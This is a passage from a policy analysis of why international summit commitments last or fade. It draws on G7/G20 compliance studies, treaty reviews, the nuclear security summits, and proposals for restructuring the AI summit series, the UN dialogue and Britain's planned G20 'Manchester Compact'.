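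**Named institutions.** *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) reviews conflicting results on promises that name an international body. Compliance with health promises was higher when they named the World Health Organization but lower when they named a different organisation. When climate promises named the UNFCCC's secretariat, compliance was higher for Canada and lower for the United States. For the G20, Kirton and colleagues found that promises naming the UNFCCC averaged 85% compliance. Once they added promises that named its agreements, meetings or funds, the average fell to 68%, about the same as for all G20 climate promises. Because the result depends so much on which promises are counted as naming the UNFCCC, it isn't a safe basis for drafting advice.

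**Ministerial meetings.** Both G20 studies found higher compliance when ministers met on the subject, plausibly because ministers can agree on details and remind their own officials. But Kirton and Cormier, using 425 G7 and G8 promises, found that meetings had no effect by themselves and were associated with lower compliance in some models. Meetings helped only when the group also had a formal mechanism for reporting on its promises, and then by two or three percentage points. For promises on development and the environment, the gain was 25 points, but the statistical support was weak. Hosts also tend to call ministers together on subjects that governments already care about, which could also explain the higher compliance.

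**Number of promises.** Kirton and Rapson found that compliance fell as a summit made more promises, reached its lowest point at 236 and then rose. All promises from the same summit have the same value for this variable, so the 5,407 marks allow a comparison of only 13 summits. According to the counts in Kirton's *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (2026), only three of these summits (Cannes, St Petersburg and Hamburg) made more than 236 promises, so the rising part of the curve depends on them.

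On climate, Kirton and colleagues found that compliance rose when the G7 made more promises and when the G20 made fewer. An article from the Global Solutions Initiative links more G20 climate promises to higher compliance, but the six high-scoring summits it compares made 42 climate promises (7.0 each) and the five low-scoring ones made 33 (6.6 each), which is hardly a difference. Kirton's 2026 paper concludes that "the more the merrier" is mostly right, citing macroeconomic policy, which has 530 promises and 81% compliance. But development has 415 promises and 68% compliance, while terrorism has 49 promises and 77% compliance.

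The sample adds to the uncertainty because analysts score the promises they consider most important rather than a random selection. Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov (2016), in *Explaining G20 and BRICS Compliance*, had scores for only 114 of the 1,511 promises the G20 had made by then. Binding wording may also reflect commitment more than create it, because leaders can easily "pledge" what their governments have already budgeted for.

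Kirton and Cormier also found that when one G7 member keeps a promise, the others are 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to keep it. They interpret this as reciprocity among equals, but it could equally mean that some promises are easy for everyone to keep.

The features in the 2008–2018 study together explained about 7% of the variation in compliance. The 2024 article reports 7.3% for the G7 and 8.3% for the G20 on a related measure that is often low even for useful models. Kirton and Rapson suggest that factors outside the G20's control mostly determine compliance, and they warn against treating their results as definitely causal. Wording and meetings may affect compliance slightly, but nobody has shown a large effect, and none of these studies measured whether a promise lasted beyond the year.

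### Treaties with and without penalties

Treaties vary more, since some have penalties and others do not. In 2022 a team including Mathieu Poirier and Steven Hoffman, who study global health law, published the first systematic review of treaties' measured effects. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Poirier's interview in *Do International Treaties Work?* (Nautilus).

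*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, compares the results of treaties in six fields on a common scale. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, with or without penalties. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms made no detectable difference.

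This is bad news for summits, which rely on transparency and have no penalties. But governments choose which treaties get enforcement, and they may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply, which could make enforcement look more effective than it is. Their choices about which treaties to join can distort results too. In the review, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child went on to have more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments signed for the diplomatic rewards and faced few consequences afterwards.

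Even if oversight adds nothing on average across a whole field, a well-designed review of an individual treaty, such as the Basel Committee's, could still make a difference. That example comes from finance, though, where treaties worked anyway.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums had larger effects, which fits the worry that broad consensus weakens a text. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signing instead of from ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks the negotiation itself, with its press attention and contact between governments, may matter more than the law that follows. That would favour summits, which consist mostly of negotiation and attention. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed after they had already begun to change, and an effect that is strongest at the start is poor evidence of durability.

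### Which climate pledges experts believe

Between September 2020 and January 2021, David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg surveyed 829 negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries, all with experience of climate diplomacy. Respondents rated how ambitious each government's Paris pledge was relative to the country's economic strength and how likely the government was to honour it.

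According to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*, the countries with the boldest pledges also had the most credible ones. Europe ranked first on both measures, while the United States and Brazil ranked last on credibility among nine large emitters. Victor sees this as a sign that the Paris framework is working, since governments free to set their own targets can promise what they are able to deliver.

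The positive link between ambition and credibility depends on how ambition is measured. The same people rated both, so a respondent who admired a government may have rated it too highly on each. When the researchers used an independent measure of ambition, based on what each country would have to do to limit warming to 1.5°C, the relationship reversed and the more ambitious pledges were rated less credible, as the depth objection predicts. Negotiators were more optimistic than scientists about their own countries, but this gap mostly disappeared when both groups judged other countries.

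The quality of a country's government explained more of the differences in credibility than expected climate damage or dependence on fossil fuels did. China scored well partly because respondents thought its administration could carry out complicated policies. Summit hosts can't improve other countries' civil services, so this finding, like the low explanatory power of the G20 studies, suggests a limit on what any summit format can achieve.

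Events since the survey have partly matched the experts' judgments. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, but Brazil has sharply reduced forest clearing under a president who took office after the survey. The respondents may have judged the governments of the day quite well, but that is different from predicting whether a country's promise will outlast the government that made it.

### Other explanations for the nuclear summits' results

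The nuclear summits produced the clearest lasting results of the four series, so it is worth asking whether their design deserves the credit.

The nuclear security summits may have had lasting results because their problem was easier. Civilian uranium sat in a limited number of buildings, and a country that shipped it all out had finished the job. If this explanation is right, the removals should have lasted while open-ended promises from the same summits faded. That is largely what happened. The uranium is gone, but the contact group is dormant and the promise of regular security reviews has faded. This comparison is stronger than most because both kinds of promise had the same leaders and sponsor and were made in the same period.

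The easy cases should also have run out, and removals did slow after 2016. But the end of the summits could explain that too, so the slowdown doesn't show which explanation is right. A countable stock isn't enough by itself either. Belarus had one and still dropped its promise, and governments left their military stocks alone. The G20's bank capital rules have lasted without any stock to remove, probably because regulators kept enforcing them.

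American funding may also explain the results. If so, countries should have given up uranium wherever the United States paid, with or without a summit, and progress should have slowed when funding fell. Some countries that never attended a summit did give up their material, and removals slowed after the summits as the IAEA's spending on nuclear security fell. A proper test would compare American spending and removals year by year before and after 2010. The usual assessments of the summits don't make this comparison.

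Money doesn't explain every lasting result. The Netherlands had all its facilities reviewed without a sponsor, and nobody paid governments to raise bank capital. Outside funding matters more for climate pledges. In an article shared by Tsinghua University, Fei Teng notes that respondents to the credibility survey in poorer countries expected high compliance, and thinks they may have been counting on climate finance. If so, how long those countries' pledges last depends on whether donors keep their promises.

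Relations among the great powers could also have produced the early success. If so, cooperation should have risen and fallen with those relations across several forums at once, and to a considerable extent it did. Russia ended its nuclear security work with the United States after the break over Ukraine in 2014. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, drawing on interviews with participants, reports that states with little earlier interest in the subject brought promises because they wanted a photograph with President Obama. Cuba and Iran, which had long disputes with Washington, criticised the initiative. The United States offered Russia the second summit, but nothing came of it.

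The main exceptions are commitments that were already part of an established institution. Russia remained co-chair of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism after 2014, and the partnership stopped only after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The parties to the amended treaty on protecting nuclear material reached consensus weeks after the invasion. Good relations seem to matter more for making new promises than for keeping those already in a treaty.

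Finally, governments may have promised what they had already planned. If so, some promises would be completed before the summit or soon after it, and states that promised nothing would take similar action. Some nuclear pledges did describe work finished before the first summit, and some countries gave up uranium without attending or promising anything there.

But uranium removals, climate plans and AI companies' safety frameworks all clustered around leaders' meetings, which we would not expect if they had been planned independently. The simplest explanation is that governments and companies had often intended to act already, and a fixed meeting made them act sooner. This effect on timing has the best evidence of any effect of design, because competing explanations have trouble accounting for the dates. However, it is little evidence of whether anyone will still be keeping the promise ten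 years later.

### Why AI differs

AI lacks most of the conditions that helped the other series. Regulators spent years phasing in Basel III, and the Paris Agreement allows five years between pledges. Those schedules suit banks and power stations, but a promise about "frontier" models may apply to different systems by the next summit. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their safety frameworks within two years of the Seoul summit. AI commitments therefore need more frequent review, and a promise tied to one technical threshold may go out of date even if everybody keeps it.

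Governments also don't own most AI technology. Leaders have started to include developers in summits, and the G7 summit at Evian in June 2026 ended with a formal session with AI executives. It was only the second formal G7 summit session with business representatives, after one with internet leaders in 2011, according to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. Private ownership alone would not rule out borrowing from the G20, since banks are private too. But bank supervisors had legal powers and daily access to banks before 2008, while the British and American AI institutes still test models by agreement with the companies. Applying the lesson from Basel III to AI would require supervisors that most countries don't have.

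Governments also cannot ship away a stock of dangerous models, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another, and a developer that deletes a model can train it again. Advanced chips are easier to count, but they have many harmless uses, so governments would have to monitor them permanently rather than eliminate them.

Rivalry may be the greatest difference between AI and nuclear security. The United States and Russia competed over weapons, but neither gained anything if terrorists stole research uranium. In AI, the United States and China are competing over the same systems that a safety agreement would restrain. Governments could still cooperate to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, a goal closer to that of nuclear security. Agreeing to limit their own leading developers is harder, and the countries that matter most may not attend. At the 2025 Johannesburg G20,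 which the United States boycotted, leaders made 195 promises. Only five were about AI, and the G7 Research Group considered most of those unambitious.

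## Proposals for the AI summits after New Delhi

Almost every plan for making the AI summits' results last would take something away, such as a host's control of the programme or a company's right to keep its test results private. A plan's chances therefore depend on who would lose something and whether they have agreed.

### Five design choices

Velasco and colleagues published the most detailed plan on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Their policy memo had 30 authors, including a British negotiator from the Seoul summit, several Chinese researchers and two employees of Google DeepMind. They weighed the options for five design choices and made a recommendation on each, though not every author agreed with every recommendation.

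| Design choice | Options considered | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation; bidding; turns by region; joint hosts | Regions take turns, and countries in the region bid |
| Secretariat | Host's own team; small core team kept between summits; independent permanent body | Small core team, plus the host's staff |
| Participants | Host's choice; fixed members; fixed members plus guests; open to all | Two tracks, one small and one wide |
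| Agenda | Host's choice; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts plan together; steering committee | Three hosts plan together |
| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting |

Countries would bid to host each summit, and a core group of leading AI countries would choose the host two years ahead. Bidding tends to favour rich countries, but a government that has to compete to host has probably worked out how to pay for the summit.

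The list of core countries that Velasco and colleagues suggest doesn't fit this rule well. Only core countries could bid to host, and the list has none from Africa or Latin America, so nobody could host when those regions' turns came. The list also omits Switzerland, so the rule would have disqualified the next host, even though the memo favours neutral venues because the major AI powers are more likely to attend. Letting any country bid, with the core group still choosing, would solve both problems.

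**Secretariat.** A fully independent secretariat would give the most continuity, but governments would have to agree on its budget and location. The OECD, for instance, already runs secretariats of this kind, but China is not a member. Velasco and colleagues therefore prefer a small team that could grow later. A treaty created the climate conferences' secretariat, whereas the AI summits would have to build one out of existing meetings. This would cost less at the start but may make later negotiations harder.

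**Agenda.** The memo's proposal is modelled on the EU, where three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme. A committee of core countries would also keep a multi-year roadmap on advanced AI, but each host would have final authority over what its summit produced. For example, the committee could have added the Seoul ministers' proposals on risk thresholds to the Paris programme, but France could still have left them out of the statement.

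**Frequency.** Velasco and colleagues worried that the early summits came too quickly for hosts to prepare. They suggested one summit a year, with a smaller meeting in between where officials would check progress on earlier promises. The gaps between summits have since grown to well over a year, and governments have no other occasion to ask one another what they have done, so an interim meeting would be more useful now.

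### Two tracks

The most important recommendation is to split the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with advanced, or "frontier", AI. Its members would be the EU and 15 countries, including the United States and China, and the leading AI companies would be observers. Membership would depend on criteria such as a country's AI abilities and whether it has legal authority over a frontier developer. Track 2 would cover AI for the public benefit and include a wider group of countries, and the host would set its agenda.

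The Seoul threshold proposals are an example of how this might work. Officials from the core countries would have met a few months after Seoul to compare drafts. The shared roadmap would have brought the results to the next summit even if the new host cared more about jobs or energy. The host could have run its own programme in Track 2 without displacing the thresholds.

The main objection is that a small club would make rules for everyone else. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that critics would raise this, and that the line between advanced AI and other AI is partly artificial. They reply that large forums struggle to reach concrete agreements and that poorer countries already have a voice in other institutions. This answers only part of the objection, since an accident with a frontier model could easily affect countries outside the club.

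The arrangement would require concessions that none of the governments concerned has agreed to. Hosts would lose control of the more prominent half of their own summit, and most of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration would lose a say on advanced AI. The United States and China would have to commit to a standing committee with each other, though each has declined to sign at least one summit text.

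### What had changed by July 2026

Velasco and colleagues reviewed progress in an update on 15 July 2026. The series had grown in scale and participation, and governments had named hosts up to 2028. The memo had called for naming three future hosts within six months, but this took about a year.

Little else had changed. According to the update, informal governance, agendas that depend on the host and an improvised secretariat limit the series' long-term influence on policy. It again recommends two tracks, a more durable secretariat, shared agenda-setting and technical meetings between summits.

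Naming future hosts was easy because those governments wanted the job. A secretariat and a shared agenda are harder, because a secretariat needs money every year and a shared agenda requires the host to give up some of its freedom while paying for the event.

### A narrower purpose

*The AI Summit Series*, a blog post by Velasco for the research centre GovAI, contains some of the same ideas. Velasco is also the memo's lead author, so the post is not independent support for it. She thinks the series needs a purpose that no other forum has, and proposes that it give companies and civil society a real part, concentrate on advanced AI, and follow the work of the AI safety institutes.

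She argues that ministers and chief executives have limited attention. They already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several UN events to attend, and will skip a meeting that offers nothing different. Those who come can't engage seriously with five workstreams in two days. A stable subject would also help less wealthy hosts, who could build on the previous summit instead of designing a new one.

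The prediction about attendance has not come true so far. New Delhi had the broadest agenda yet, and the United States, China and the leading American developers all signed something there. Velasco's worry about substance has held up better, since few of the promises made there can be checked.

Following the institutes' work would also create a problem with China, which does not belong to their international network. The memo warns that relying heavily on the network could discourage countries outside it. Members could reduce this problem by opening some technical meetings to Chinese researchers, but they would have to share testing methods that some now treat as a matter of national security.

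### Moving the work to the United Nations

The UN is the obvious alternative for governments that dislike small, selective groups of countries. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 170 countries took part, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of AI governance at the opening.

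The meeting was better prepared than most AI summits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that the AI summits' agenda would probably have widened under many different hosts, because most governments want help using AI more than they want rules for frontier developers.

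The dialogue's two co-chairs wrote a summary of it. The recurring themes included the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights, children and international cooperation, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN's scientific panel also presented its first report, but the panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence.

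A more ambitious plan, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), proposes spreading several concrete outcomes over the dialogue's first two sessions, including a framework on capacity and access and a mechanism for making national rules compatible. It warns against two days of scripted national statements.

The UN is limited to what its members accept. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, conceding that the UN is "always the sum of 193 member states". The United States sent working-level officials to Geneva, and it had voted against the appointments to the scientific panel. The dialogue is not yet a permanent body, and its mandate covers only one more session unless the General Assembly extends it.

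Velasco and colleagues suggest that the summits and the UN share information and align their schedules, which would leave the UN to handle questions that concern every country. This division of labour would require much less of summit hosts and the United States than a complete UN takeover, in which hosts would lose their event and the United States would have to accept a forum it has kept at a distance.

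### Smaller groups and a US–China channel

Others think cooperation between the United States and China matters much more than the number of countries involved. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's first report, the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for 15%. Participants in a July 2026 discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific issues. Their examples were responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download, and reporting risks that AI poses to the financial system.

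There is some precedent. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders know, that promise required neither country to change much. Sharing information about incidents would be a bigger concession, because each government would be telling its main rival about weaknesses in its own companies' systems. Tanner and colleagues report no agreement on either of the suggested subjects, and say distrust is holding back cooperation.

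For now, China and the United States are each building their own group. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization gained 29 signatories in Shanghai in July 2026. None was Western, and some of the Brookings participants thought the organization was mostly for show. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Members of each group gain access to technology or influence over rules, but they have less reason to accept limits that the other side doesn't accept.

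The G7 is an older small group, but it does not include China. Its leaders also left the Hiroshima reporting framework out of their texts at Evian in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, although companies are supposed to use channels like it to report on their New Delhi promises.

### What Switzerland has decided for Geneva

The Swiss Federal Council has set two priorities for the Geneva summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, whose theme is innovation and trust. One is AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for everyone, and the other is its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is more prominent here than in the New Delhi declaration, but the safety priority concerns how people use AI, and neither priority mentions frontier models.

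Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads preparations for the Swiss summit, told the UN dialogue that one of the issues Switzerland would emphasise was participation by everyone, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wanted closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses. Broad participation is sensible because a country that has never been invited has little reason to carry out what others decide.

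Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, coordinates the work as the government's delegate. Her tasks include recruiting senior participants and encouraging initiatives that the summit could launch. Few AI summit envoys have run an organisation funded by many governments, as she has.

The Swiss government expects to spend 6 million Swiss francs on the main event, less than a tenth of what Britain spends each year on its AI Security Institute. Existing budgets will cover the cost, with contributions from third parties, according to the Swiss Federal Council (2026). Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Rösti was confident of success despite the fairly small budget. The estimate covers only the event, so any follow-up work would need separate funding.

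The government has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results, but business will still have a voice. The association digitalswitzerland is an official partner, and its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* tells members that the association can "contribute directly to shaping" the summit. The two statements are compatible if partners contribute ideas and sponsors contribute money, but outsiders will have trouble telling the two roles apart unless the hosts publish who asked for what. A consultation in April 2026 drew 55 submissions, which ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) summarises without naming anyone.

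Switzerland prepared its bid with India, and President Guy Parmelin said his country looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, according to Swissinfo (2026). So three successive hosts are already in contact, much as Velasco and colleagues wanted, but have not published a shared programme.

The published Swiss plans contain no core group on advanced AI. Switzerland could add one without changing its theme, but it would have to let other governments set part of the agenda and explain to the rest why they were excluded. It has reason to consider this because governments that want to discuss access and skills will have other opportunities within a few weeks. The UN dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and the UN's AI for Good summit will take place alongside the Geneva summit.

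### The Manchester Compact

Britain has chosen a different forum for the risks it first raised at Bletchley Park. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his government sets out four aims:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
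2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third aims are the easiest to turn into promises that someone could check. They would also demand less of American companies, because California's law already has rules on reporting incidents and the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors. Developers in countries without such rules would have to change more. The first aim would be very demanding if governments took it literally, because a company would have to hold back any system that its staff could not reliably control.

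The G20 has some advantages over the AI summits. It includes both the United States and China, and 12 of the 16 members that Velasco and colleagues proposed for Track 1 already belong to it. Its sherpas also meet all year. If the plan works, the two forums could divide the work roughly as the memo recommended, with advanced AI in Manchester and the wider agenda in Geneva. South Korea, which hosted the second AI summit, is due to chair the G20 in 2028, so the subject might get a second year on the G20 agenda.

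But every G20 member has to accept a joint text. Burnham has to deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within his own government and warnings from technology companies, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. He hopes to repeat the success of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who got members to agree on stronger financial regulation. But Burnham is asking governments to act before a disaster comparable to the financial crisis, which had already cost every member money when Brown sought agreement.

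The United States would have to accept international standards after choosing a voluntary approach at home. Its June 2026 executive order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing for frontier models, so it could probably sign a voluntary compact but not one that lets outsiders block a release. China would have to let independent experts examine its developers. Neither country has agreed. Burnham has spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to call OpenAI's, but his office mentions no conversation with a Chinese company.

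Britain presents itself as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). China may be hard to convince, since Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. Britain's one concrete offer is to share its AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami.

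The British government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids a British rule that clashes with a later global one. However, Britain is asking other governments to accept checks on their developers that it does not yet require by law, and if the talks in Manchester fail, it will have neither a compact nor a law of its own.
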